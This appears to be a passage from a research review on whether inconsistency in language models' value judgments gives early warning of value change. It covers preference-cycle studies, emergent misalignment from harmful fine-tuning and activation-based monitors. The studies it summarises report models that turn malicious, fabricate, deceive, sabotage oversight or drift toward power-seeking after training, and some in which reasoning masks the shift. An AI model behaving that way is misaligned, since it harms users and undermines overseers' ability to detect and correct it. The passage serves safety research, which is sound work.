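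To check whether the excess deficit came from mixing wordings or orders, they repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, and the excess remained significant every time. For the pedestrians, the typical excess over the simulated deficit ranged from 0.026 in GPT-OSS 20B to 0.092 in OLMo 3 7B. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was only 0.0002, which is statistically detectable but too small to matter in practice.

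The paper concludes that no single set of preferences can explain the violations if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Mazeika and colleagues, however, let every outcome have its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have average scores of 1, 0 and −0.5 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 3.5. The model then picks A over B 84% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, but A over C only 77% of the time, because C's score fluctuates so much. The deficit is 0.07, even though all three options are scored on one scale. Unequal noise could therefore account for some of the violations that Chawla and colleagues found.

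Noise can't account for all of a fixed model's contradictions. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. No set of average scores can produce this cycle of majority choices, even if the scores vary more for some outcomes than for others.

The letters that labelled the options may also have contributed. According to the paper's procedure, the researchers drew two letters at random for each pair and kept them for every repetition. If a model favoured one letter over the other, the results for that pair would shift under all eight conditions, and the test would count the shift as structure. Chawla and colleagues mention label effects as something to check in the same way, but they checked only wording and order.

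### Estimating the number of orderings

If one ranking isn't enough, several might be. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model resembles a parliament, because it learns from millions of authors with incompatible values and then from many people who rate its answers. In their mixture model, each answer starts with a random draw of one of up to five orderings, and ordering k has weight π_k. With probability α_k the choice is then a coin toss, which represents a model that refuses to take the dilemma seriously and picks at random. Otherwise it follows the scores θ in that ordering, so the probability of choosing i over j is

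α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−(θ_ik − θ_jk))).

The effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k), where π_k is the weight of ordering k, counts a minor ordering for less than a dominant one. In human answers to the Moral Machine, the model found three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which give an effective number of about 2.6. Three equal weights would have given 3. The dominant ordering favors children and pregnant women, and the second favors doctors, executives and people who obey the traffic signal.

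| Model | Pedestrians | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

*The fitting procedure converged poorly.

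The estimates near 5 are doubtful. The method allowed at most five orderings, and in tests on simulated data it recovered up to four well but did worse with five. A limit of ten might have given different estimates for these models.

The mixture also leaves many contradictions unexplained. In eight combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had only one ordering, even though the earlier test had rejected a single noisy ranking. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the typical excess deficit was 0.077, among the largest in the study, yet the effective number of orderings was 1.0. These violations must come from something other than several orderings, such as unequal noise or scores that depend on the comparison.

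The strongest evidence for the mixture is that it could predict choices it hadn't been fitted to. The researchers hid a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the hidden choices, repeating this until every pair had been hidden once. In most cases, the mixture matched or beat a single ranking, with or without coin tosses. Habits tied to the random letters of one pair couldn't help predict other pairs, so this evidence is less vulnerable to the labelling problem. The gains were largest for pedestrians and half-lives. They were small or absent for city populations, although the fit had found between two and five orderings there in four of the seven models. The effective number alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the extra orderings are real.

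Models can also contradict themselves about facts, such as city populations. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the dominant one. Violations occurred in 13.8% of triples that included Denver, compared with an average of 5.7%. Confusion about facts can produce the same pattern as competing moral views, so if the options in a value test depend on facts, cycles could increase just because an update had confused the model about those facts.

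Pairwise choices can't always identify the orderings a model follows. A model that follows A-B-C half the time and C-B-A half the time picks each option in every pair with probability 0.5. So does a model that alternates between B-A-C and C-A-B, or one that tosses a coin. The fit separates these cases only through its assumptions about scores and noise. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the orderings, and that they can't distinguish several orderings from noise that affects similar options together. For instance, if a model's concern about age varied between answers, all elderly pedestrians would move up or down its ranking together.

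### Moral rankings that depend on presentation

Wasson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. They asked each model which of two minor wrongs was morally worse, and read first-token probabilities instead of sampling answers. One question might compare a boy throwing rocks at cows with a student copying a classmate's exam. Across the questions, the wrongs violated seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the concerns behind moral judgment: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity.

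Seven principles form 21 pairs. The researchers used six groups of examples, from severe to mild, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 choice sets per model and 60 in all. They checked each set against three conditions.

| Model | One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time | One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | A mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
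| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| All five models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

If a model chose between each pair of options by an independent coin toss, its choices would form a single ranking of seven options only 0.24% of the time, so finding one in 36 of 60 sets is far from random. But the other 24 sets contain cycles among the models' majority choices. Because the researchers read the probabilities directly, collecting more answers could not have removed these cycles, which makes them some of the clearest evidence that contradictions can be structural.

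Much of that structure depends on which option comes first. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the list of violations where there was no ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons, though two closely matched principles trading places was enough to count as a change. In 8 of the 30, reversal changed whether a single ranking existed at all. Some changes were much larger than a swap between close principles. In one group of examples, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst, but ranked them second from last when the options were reversed. An evaluator who used only one order might mistake this position effect for a moral priority.

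The contradictions nearly disappeared when the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models then had a single ranking that was also compatible with a mixture. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini had identical rankings. Yet none of Gemini's 12 separate sets was compatible with a mixture. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none from the separate sets. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact.

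An invented example shows how an average can produce a ranking that the model never used.

| | P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | B, A, C |
| Second set | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | A, C, B |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.85 | A, B, C |

If several sets are each compatible with a mixture, their average is too, because it is a larger mixture. Sets that fail the test can also average to one that passes, so averaging can create apparent agreement with a mixture but never destroy it. With single rankings, averaging can do either. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which two sets with consistent rankings average to a cycle.

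Averaging over both orders of the options cancels much of a simple preference for the first one, and the average across many examples may predict a model's overall tendency well. But an average is a bad basis for measuring incoherence because it removes the disagreement that the evaluator wants to count.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

The third challenge to a single stable scale used Mazeika and colleagues' own outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues built seven-step ladders, each with an original outcome in the middle and three worse and three better versions that changed one relevant property. For "a human is happy for ten minutes", the versions ranged from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of the person's life. GPT-5.5 then checked the order of the steps, and the researchers kept 100 of 146 ladders.

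When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average across 15 configurations. The harder test compared each of the ladder's seven steps with 30 fixed outcomes from outside the ladder. Models chose between each step and each fixed outcome 20 times, ten in each order. A model passed for a given ladder and fixed outcome if it never chose the ladder outcome less often as that outcome improved. On average, models passed only 59.5% of the time.

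In one failure, GLM-4.5 had to choose between a person's happiness and saving an alligator's life. Ajayi and colleagues show on their website that, as the level of happiness rose, the model's probability of choosing it fell between the third and fourth steps and again between the sixth and seventh. Each fall implies a cycle in the strength of preference, because the model prefers the happier state to the less happy one in a direct comparison but is less willing to choose it over the alligator.

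A test this strict can fail a coherent model through sampling noise. Suppose a model's true probabilities of choosing the seven steps are 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90. With 20 independent answers per step, the observed win rates would rise without a dip only about 40% of the time. If the model were indifferent, with a probability of 0.5 at every step, the curve would pass about 0.2% of the time. A failed curve would therefore be almost no evidence about a model's values when the model is nearly indifferent.

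But Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so their 20 answers were far from independent. Each model should have given nearly the same answer in all ten repetitions of an order, and the reported win rates are mostly close to 0 or 1. Ordinary sampling noise therefore probably caused fewer failures than the calculation suggests. When two options are nearly tied, however, a small position effect can decide all ten answers. If the fifth step wins in both orders but the sixth wins only when it comes first, the win rate falls from 1 at the fifth step to 0.5 at the sixth. The wording of a step can have the same effect, and repeating the question doesn't average it out.

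Two further measures show that the models did respond to the ladders. The best-fitting curve that never falls explained an average of 93% of the variation in win rates, and 77.2% of curves had a statistically significant upward trend. The typical failure is therefore a dip in a curve that mostly rises. Such dips are less serious than random preferences, but they still make a model's next choice harder to predict.

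A flat curve also passes the strict test, which complicates comparisons between models. The table shows the share of curves that never fell and the share with a significant trend, for models tested with reasoning off and on.

| Model | Never fell, reasoning off | Never fell, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
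| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the share of curves that never fell in five of the six models, by up to 33 percentage points, and lowered it in GLM-4.5. In all six, it reduced the share of curves with an upward trend. Perhaps reasoning made some choices so one-sided that the win rate stayed at 0 or 1 from the bottom of the ladder to the top. Such a curve passes, but it doesn't show that the model responds to better outcomes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best pass rate and the weakest evidence of a trend, which fits this explanation. The gains from reasoning may be partly real, though, since the GPT-5.4 models also moved closer to curves that never fall.

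A version of GLM-4.5 trained on raw text but not as an assistant had the lowest pass rate, 10.1%. The researchers scored it from its token probabilities instead of counting answers. These probabilities rarely tie exactly, so dips too small to show up in 20 answers count as failures. This difference in scoring may explain part of the gap between this model and the others.

Ajayi and colleagues also found lower pass rates on religion and personal freedom than on life and species, and argue that general imprecision would have spread failures evenly. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but religion had only one ladder, personal freedom three, and life and species four, so a few awkwardly worded steps could explain the difference.

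### How a mixture can predict well and still fail

Chawla and colleagues found that several orderings often predict choices better than one, but Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of 60 choice sets were compatible with any mixture of orderings. These results seem to conflict. Differing definitions can't explain the conflict, because any probabilities that the first study's mixture could produce would pass the second study's test. That test allows any number of orderings with any weights, and also covers coin tosses and the kind of noise in the first study's model.

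| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters | Five widely used models, none of them in the other study |
| Answers | Repeated samples from four wordings and both orders | First-token probabilities for one wording, one order at a time |
| Reasoning | On in some models | Off |
| Options | 50 pedestrians, jokes, cities or isotopes | Seven moral violations |
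| Criterion | Better predictions than one ranking | An exact fit to some mixture |

The criterion probably matters most. A mixture can improve predictions without describing the choices exactly, and Chawla and colleagues didn't test whether the description was exact. Wasson and colleagues required an exact description, within a small numerical tolerance whose value the paper doesn't state.

An exact fit is especially hard for a decisive model. If it picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.99 each, a mixture must pick A over C with probability at least 0.98. A model that picks A over C with probability 0.95 fails, although few people would call it confused. In the second study, GPT-5.2 had six sets in which it followed one ranking at least 90% of the time, but only five sets compatible with a mixture. Llama 4 had one such set and none compatible with a mixture. At least two decisive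 sets therefore failed the mixture test.

Pooling probably accounts for more of the difference. The mixture model has no term for wording or position, so some of its orderings may be responses to a particular wording or to an option being listed first. The second study's choice sets keep the two presentation orders separate, and four of its five models passed after averaging. One way to settle the question would be to run both analyses on the same answers, first keeping the wordings and orders separate and then combining them.

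Failing the mixture test also doesn't rule out several orderings, because the test assumes that each ordering has the same weight for every pair. If a question about children brings out one ordering and a question about criminals brings out another, the weights depend on the question, and even a perfectly reliable cycle is possible. That fits the dependence on position and context in all these studies. But an explanation that allows a different ordering for each question can fit any choices, so it is testable only if researchers can predict beforehand which ordering each question will bring out.

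On balance, the evidence suggests that sampling noise is not the only source of contradictions in fixed models. A single scale still summarizes preferences well when outcomes are far apart, but several orderings better summarize some closer choices. Position and wording explain much of the rest. How much each contributes is unknown, partly because no study has applied all these tests to the same model.

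### If the weights of the orderings shift

If a model has several orderings, an update might change how often it uses each one without changing any of them. In the earlier example, one ordering was clinic, school, library and the other was library, clinic, school. Suppose a model draws one of them at random for each answer, and draws the library-first ordering with probability w. The model always prefers the clinic to the school, and it chooses the library over either with probability w. It produces a cycle when it picks the school over the library and the library over the clinic, which happens with probability w(1 − w).

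| Weight of the library-first ordering | Library chosen over clinic | Cycles | Majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9% | clinic, school, library |
| 30% | 30% | 21% | clinic, school, library |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | tie |
| 70% | 70% | 21% | library, clinic, school |
| 90% | 90% | 9% | library, clinic, school |

Incoherence and direction change together here. The cycle rate is exactly half the retest disagreement on the choice between library and clinic, so it gives no earlier warning than the choice probability does. The two orderings stay the same throughout, so a rise in cycles wouldn't show that the model had acquired a new value or lost an old one.

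This is an inference from the arithmetic, because the studies in this section tested each model at one moment and didn't track weights shifting during training or after an update. The closest comparison is between two models in the same family. Chawla and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between the pedestrian rankings of Gemma 3 12B and the newer Gemma 4 31B. The effective number of orderings was 1.9 in the older model and 1.0 in the newer one, and the typical excess deficit fell from 0.086 to 0.033. A large difference in values thus came with less incoherence. But the models also differ in size, and comparing two finished models can't show whether incoherence rose on the way from the older model's values to the newer one's.

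If the weights shift, an evaluator would learn more from estimating them at each test than from counting cycles, because the weights show which ordering is gaining weight. Every test would need to use the same items, wordings and orders, and the evaluator would need to check that the estimates predict choices left out of the fit. The evaluator should also keep the results for each wording and order separate. The original contradictions and the effect of reversing the options both disappeared in Wasson and colleagues' averages, so a change in either could go unnoticed.

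## Experiments that change a model and test it along the way

Researchers who train a model themselves can test whether incoherence rises before the model's values change, because they can save a checkpoint every few training steps. A checkpoint's parameters are fixed, so an evaluator can ask it the same questions hundreds of times and measure both choice probabilities and disagreement at the same point in training. The researchers also know when the change began and what caused it, and they can repeat the run with harmless data to see how often false alarms occur. Outside evaluators of a commercial model rarely have any of these advantages.

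Even with checkpoints, the order in which a test detects two changes can mislead. Suppose fabricated answers and malicious answers both start to increase at the first training step, fabrication by 8 percentage points per step and malice by 1. A test that can only detect changes of at least 5 points will detect fabrication at step 1 and malice at step 5, so fabrication will seem to start four steps earlier. Fabrication would still give an earlier warning, but an evaluator could get much of the same warning by asking more questions about malice.

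Most experiments of this kind track how often answers are harmful, false or on one side of an issue. They don't use disagreement among value judgments as a main measure, although several include the repeated answers needed to calculate it.

### When stances move in post-training

*Value Drifts* comes closest to testing the hypothesis because it tracked value judgments through training. The researchers took four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters that had learned only from raw text. They trained each one to imitate example answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The examples were either real conversations with a chatbot (WildChat) or synthetic (Alpaca). At every checkpoint, the model answered each of 550 questions five times. The questions covered 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

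Stances shifted very early in training. In Llama-3 3B trained on WildChat, the weight of neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When trained on Alpaca instead, the same model became more supportive by 0.15. Both shifts matched the majority stance in the training data, where 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

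The next stage was preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. With two widely used datasets, the paper reports minimal change, mostly because the better and worse answers took similar stances. "Minimal" slightly understates the change, as one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27. The researchers then wrote pairs that took opposite sides. When they rewarded support for immigration, another method, DPO, raised it by 0.53 in Llama-3 3B, and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO, which penalises departures from the starting model, left it unchanged.

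This study shows only that the stances changed. It averaged the five answers to each question into one distribution, which hides any disagreement between them. If a topic comes out half supportive and half opposed, the model may have answered each question the same way all five times, or it may have split three to two on every question. The stored answers would show which of these happened.

Even so, a warning would be hard to find during supervised fine-tuning. In the WildChat runs, the checkpoints were 500 steps apart, and much of the change happened in the first tenth of training. The starting models had also not been trained as assistants, so their answers probably varied a lot at first, and disagreement among them could well have fallen as the stances formed. SimPO's shift on immigration took about a third of its training run, which would give an evaluator more chances to test the model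 before the change was complete.

### Fabrication as an early signal

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) claim in *Emergent Misalignment* that fabrication is a leading indicator of malicious behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in six runs, using normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions of medical and mathematical data, and tested the model every two steps. GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies from 0 to 100 for fabrication and for malice, meaning an active wish to harm or manipulate. A third score, for coherence, measured only fluency, so none of the three scores counted contradictions.

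In medicine, fabrication began to rise at step 2 and malice at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, the malice score was 30.88 with the mild data and 47.03 with the strong data. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* says that fabrication spiked about 18 to 22 checkpoints before malice emerged. This can't be the gap between the first rises, because with a test every two steps, steps 14 to 16 are only the seventh and eighth checkpoints.

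| | Fabrication | Malice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rise | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoints 7 to 8 | 6 to 7 checkpoints |
| Peak | Checkpoints 10 to 30 | Checkpoints 15 to 40 | 5 to 10 checkpoints, comparing the ends of the ranges |
| Claimed lead | | | 18 to 22 checkpoints |

The slides don't define the lead. It may refer to the peaks, since fabrication in a single run could have peaked at checkpoint 15 and malice at checkpoint 35. But a lead between peaks has little value as a warning, because malice would already be well under way when fabrication peaked. A lead of 6 or 7 checkpoints is 12 to 14 training steps, or about 3% of the run. An automatic rule could stop training in that time, although Park and colleagues didn't test one.

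The mathematical runs are a bigger problem for the claim. Fabrication rose above 60, but malice stayed below 0.75. If fabrication had set off an alarm in both misaligned versions of both datasets, two of the four alarms would have been false. Park and colleagues suggest that fabrication comes first because it only requires a model to relax what it learned about accuracy, while malice requires undoing its safety training. A simpler possibility is that the early rise in fabrication just shows the model learning its training material, since training on wrong answers teaches a model to give wrong answers.

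Fabrication can also increase without broad malice after other kinds of training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), describes a model that learned to cheat on coding problems. It fabricated, deceived and sabotaged oversight more often, yet scored 0% on the study's main test for misalignment. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on harmless answers written by people, and after 5 to 10 steps its replies became mildly incoherent (in the sense of poor quality) and mildly misaligned. An evaluator using fabrication as an alarm would therefore need to know how much it rises after harmless training.

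### Which change comes first in larger models

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, worked with much larger models and often found a different order. They fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separately on secure code. They saved checkpoints about every five steps in runs of about 40 steps. In their main test, each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly worse after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

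Only 2 of the 12 models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and another 3 did so in one. In these seven runs, the models learned most of the skill of writing insecure code before they became measurably misaligned. At the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, they had acquired 93% of that skill on average, and between 75% and 100% in individual runs. This pattern is useful for deciding when to stop training, but learning the skill is a poor warning sign, because the models presumably learned it in many of the other runs too without becoming misaligned. Alignment may also have started to decline at earlier checkpoints, by too little to produce a significant difference.

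Schreiber and Goldstein also tested truthfulness, using the TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions. Five of the runs on code lost both alignment and truthfulness.

| Run | Last step before misalignment | Last step before untruthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second run | 36 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second run | 28 | 32 |
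| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 36 |

Alignment fell first in three of these runs, truthfulness fell first in one, and the two tied in another. In two of the three runs where alignment fell first, the gap was four steps, or about one checkpoint. The other two gaps were large but in opposite directions, so these runs don't support a fixed order.

The results for medical advice contradict those of Park and colleagues more directly. All 12 models became misaligned when Schreiber and Goldstein trained them on reckless medical advice, on average at 38.6% progress. Only 7 lost truthfulness, and they tended to do so late, at around 88% progress. The studies used models of different sizes and different measures, since TruthfulQA tests for popular errors and the other study scored invented facts. Still, the comparison makes it hard to assume that models generally lose truthfulness before they become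 malicious.

Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the behaviours closest to the training material change first. Reckless medical advice is close to questions about harm, while insecure code is further away. This would explain most, but not all, of the results. If a change spreads outwards from the training material, answers to questions near that material should for a while contradict answers to related questions further away. An evaluator could test this by sorting value questions by their similarity to the training data and counting contradictions between the near and far groups at each checkpoint. The three completions per sentence in this study can't replace such a test, because they measure only retest disagreement.

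Arnold and Lörch (2025), whom Schreiber and Goldstein cite, also found that alignment declined late, after changes in style and persona had peaked, and that it accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, the same research found that the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data push on the model's parameters, peaked well before the behaviour changed. This earlier signal is available only to whoever runs the training. Its usefulness would depend on how often it also peaks in harmless runs, since a model has to adapt to new data in those too.

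### Whether internal readings lead behaviour

A change inside a model might be detectable before its answers change. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tested an alarm based on internal activity in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the researchers gave each model contrasting instructions, such as to be a safe assistant or to have no safety limits, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. They did this for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, which gave them seven directions. Every ten steps during fine-tuning, they measured how far the activity had moved in each direction. They used these seven measurements to estimate how often the model would give misaligned answers, and an estimate above 6% set off the alarm.

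The alarm was accurate. On three datasets not used for calibration, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and went off at 5 of 251 safe ones. An alarm based on training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints. But the first alarm gave little advance notice, with a median lead of zero and an average of 0.4 steps.

This is partly because the researchers fitted the alarm to the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint, so a perfect alarm would go off exactly when behaviour crossed the threshold. To look for advance warning, they could have fitted it to the rate several checkpoints later. Their readings were also ten steps apart, which is too far apart to measure a lead of five steps. Some results suggest that earlier warning signs may exist. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later crossed the threshold, and with risky financial advice the average lead was 10 steps for Llama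 and 3.3 for Qwen, though it was zero for Mistral and Gemma.

As a control, the researchers also collected harmful advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write harmless answers to the same prompts. Training on the harmless answers moved the internal readings 72% as far as harmful training did in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen, yet fewer than 0.5% of the models' answers became misaligned. The distance alone would have been misleading. The pattern across the seven traits was more informative, and it kept false alarms to 0.9% of safe checkpoints. A disagreement rate has no such pattern, so if harmless training also makes a model's answers less consistent, the rate alone couldn't distinguish harmless training from harmful training.

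Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad answers, then examined its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity into simpler components. One component responds to speech by morally questionable characters. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the score for misaligned answers was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The researchers propose using such components in an early-warning system. The internal measure was more sensitive than the misalignment score, which makes an earlier alarm plausible, but the researchers did not follow one model over time. They trained a separate model on each share of bad data and tested it at the end of training.

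### Graded doses and a model that reasons

Kaplan also varied the share of harmful answers in the training data, and was much more careful than most about measurement error. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't have a separate reasoning phase. He trained every version on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, so the versions differed only in the share of harmful answers. The main test used 30 questions about self-interest, each in six paraphrases, to check whether a model would decline resources, access or influence that its task didn't require. Another 30 questions were about being stopped or modified, and 35 requests were plainly harmful.

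In a null test, every version answered all the questions twice to measure noise. Across 40 versions, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, and the difference was statistically significant in two cases, as chance would predict. With reasoning on, the test could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points in Qwen. With reasoning off, the answers varied more, and a shift had to reach about 6.5 to 8 points to be reliably detected.

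The table gives the share of self-interest answers that the classifier judged aligned. Most of the percentages come from adding Kaplan's reported shifts to the rate for the version trained only on correct advice.

| Qwen version | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 96% | 83% | 13 points |
| 0% harmful | 97% | 88% | 9 points |
| 25% harmful | 97% | 83% | 14 points |
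| 50% harmful | 96% | 73% | 23 points |
| 75% harmful | 95% | 57% | 38 points |
| 90% harmful | 88% | 52% | 36 points |
| 100% harmful | 85% | 45% | 40 points |

Llama behaved as Qwen did without reasoning, dropping 19 points at 75% harmful and 31 points at 100%. In Qwen, a little reasoning hid most of the change. At 75% harmful, the shift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide part of the shift, but that result is less certain.

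Kaplan considers several explanations for the gap. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the original safety training. And since reasoning makes nearly all answers aligned, it leaves less room for differences to appear, although that can't explain a gap of this size. The model is unlikely to be hiding bad intentions, because its reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation.

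Kaplan's results also limit how much warning a disagreement rate could have given an evaluator who left the model's reasoning on. If two answers to the same question disagree when one is aligned and the other is unaligned, each disagreeing pair contains exactly one unaligned answer, so the share of disagreeing pairs can't exceed twice the share of unaligned answers. This limit is about 7% for the version trained on correct advice and about 9% for the version trained on 75% harmful advice. Reasoning hid almost any possible rise in this kind of disagreement, along with the shift itself. Contradictions on other topics, or between finer categories of answer, could still have increased.

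Disagreement between answers given with and without reasoning is a more promising candidate. At 75% harmful, at least 38% of answer pairs would clash if an evaluator compared the two modes. The gap widened across doses that barely changed the reasoned answers, and at 90% those answers changed too. That looks like a leading indicator, but Kaplan did not test it as one. Each dose had its own version of the model, so the results show the order of changes by dose, not over time.

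The gap before fine-tuning was also 13 points, almost the same as at 25% harmful. An evaluator who knew only that the modes disagreed by 14 points could not tell a moderately contaminated model from an untouched one. Because the reasoned answers hardly changed up to 75%, the gap gave almost no information beyond the answers without reasoning, which anyone able to turn reasoning off could track directly. It is not yet known whether a shift in the unreasoned answers predicts a later shift in the reasoned ones. A researcher could find out by training one model for longer on a fixed mixture and testing both modes at every checkpoint, with harmless runs for comparison.

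In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score fell by only 2.6 points, within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. A single incoherence rate for all topics could likewise miss a change confined to a few of them. In the heavily contaminated versions with reasoning off, answers to paraphrases of the same question tended to shift together, which suggests that harmful training changed answers to some questions much more than others. If so, contradictions between answers to related questions might rise more than disagreement between paraphrases.

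Kaplan's internal readings rose with the share of harmful content in the training data, even when reasoning hid the change in the answers. At 25% harmful content, the power-seeking reading had moved 20% of the way to its full shift, but two training runs on the same data could differ by 16%, so this was barely above the noise. The harmlessness reading had already moved 54% of the way, although Kaplan warns that this measure is the noisiest. Training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did. As in the extreme sports experiment, a large internal change was not enough to show that the change was harmful.

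### When context accumulates and the parameters stay fixed

A model's answers can shift during a conversation without any training, so researchers can treat each turn like a checkpoint. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in a model's stated belief or chosen action after context builds up. The context may come from another agent trying to change the model's position, or from reading and research not meant to change it.

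Comparing answers with and without the context measures the size of a shift, but not whether inconsistency came before it. To find out, a researcher would have to ask several related questions after every turn, using copies of the conversation so that the questions don't become part of the context under study.

Recording both statements and actions offers another measure of incoherence, since a model contradicts itself when it says it opposes deception and then chooses a deceptive action. If stated beliefs usually changed before actions, an evaluator could watch for a mismatch between the two as an early warning. The mismatch would give no warning if both changed at the same turn.

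In one of Kaplan's tests, accumulated context visibly affected the model without changing its values. He placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation, written as if the original Qwen had given the answers. With reasoning on, Qwen's self-interest score stayed within 1 point of its score after 100 correct exchanges, and it gave no harmful medical advice. But it left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered because it ran out of tokens while reasoning, compared with none after the correct exchanges. An evaluator who treated the unanswered questions as a warning of changed values would have raised a false alarm, at least for as long as the test lasted.

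Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied lead time explicitly. They asked nine models 700 questions with known answers and then pushed back for up to eight rounds, for example by claiming that experts disagreed. They used survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event, to predict the round in which a model would first abandon its correct answer. Their monitor flagged most of the failing conversations several turns before the model gave in, while keeping false alerts modest.

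An abrupt change from one user message to the next made failure more likely. Greater total change over the conversation was associated with a lower risk, which the researchers interpret as adaptation. This association may also arise because conversations have to last a while to accumulate much change.

Li and colleagues predict inconsistency itself, so their success doesn't show that inconsistency predicts anything else. Their monitor also relied largely on the user's messages, the subject and which model was being used. Still, their method would suit a test of the early-warning hypothesis well. At each turn, a researcher would estimate the probability that a value judgment flips, given that it hasn't flipped yet, and then check whether disagreement at the previous turn improves the estimate. Şenol looked for warnings of lost accuracy in long conversations and found none that worked across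 models, which is a reason not to expect too much.

### Small models, deliberate harm and few runs

Many of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Size could greatly affect the timing, because Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models above 200 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. A precursor in a 7-billion-parameter model may appear at a different point in a larger one, or not at all.

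Researchers also mostly chose data that they expected to corrupt the model, so harmful changes were probably far more common than they are among ordinary updates. A larger share of alarms would be false among ordinary updates. *Value Drifts* used ordinary training data, but its models were forming their stances as assistants for the first time. None of these experiments closely matches the case of a released model that slowly shifts as a company trains it on customer conversations.

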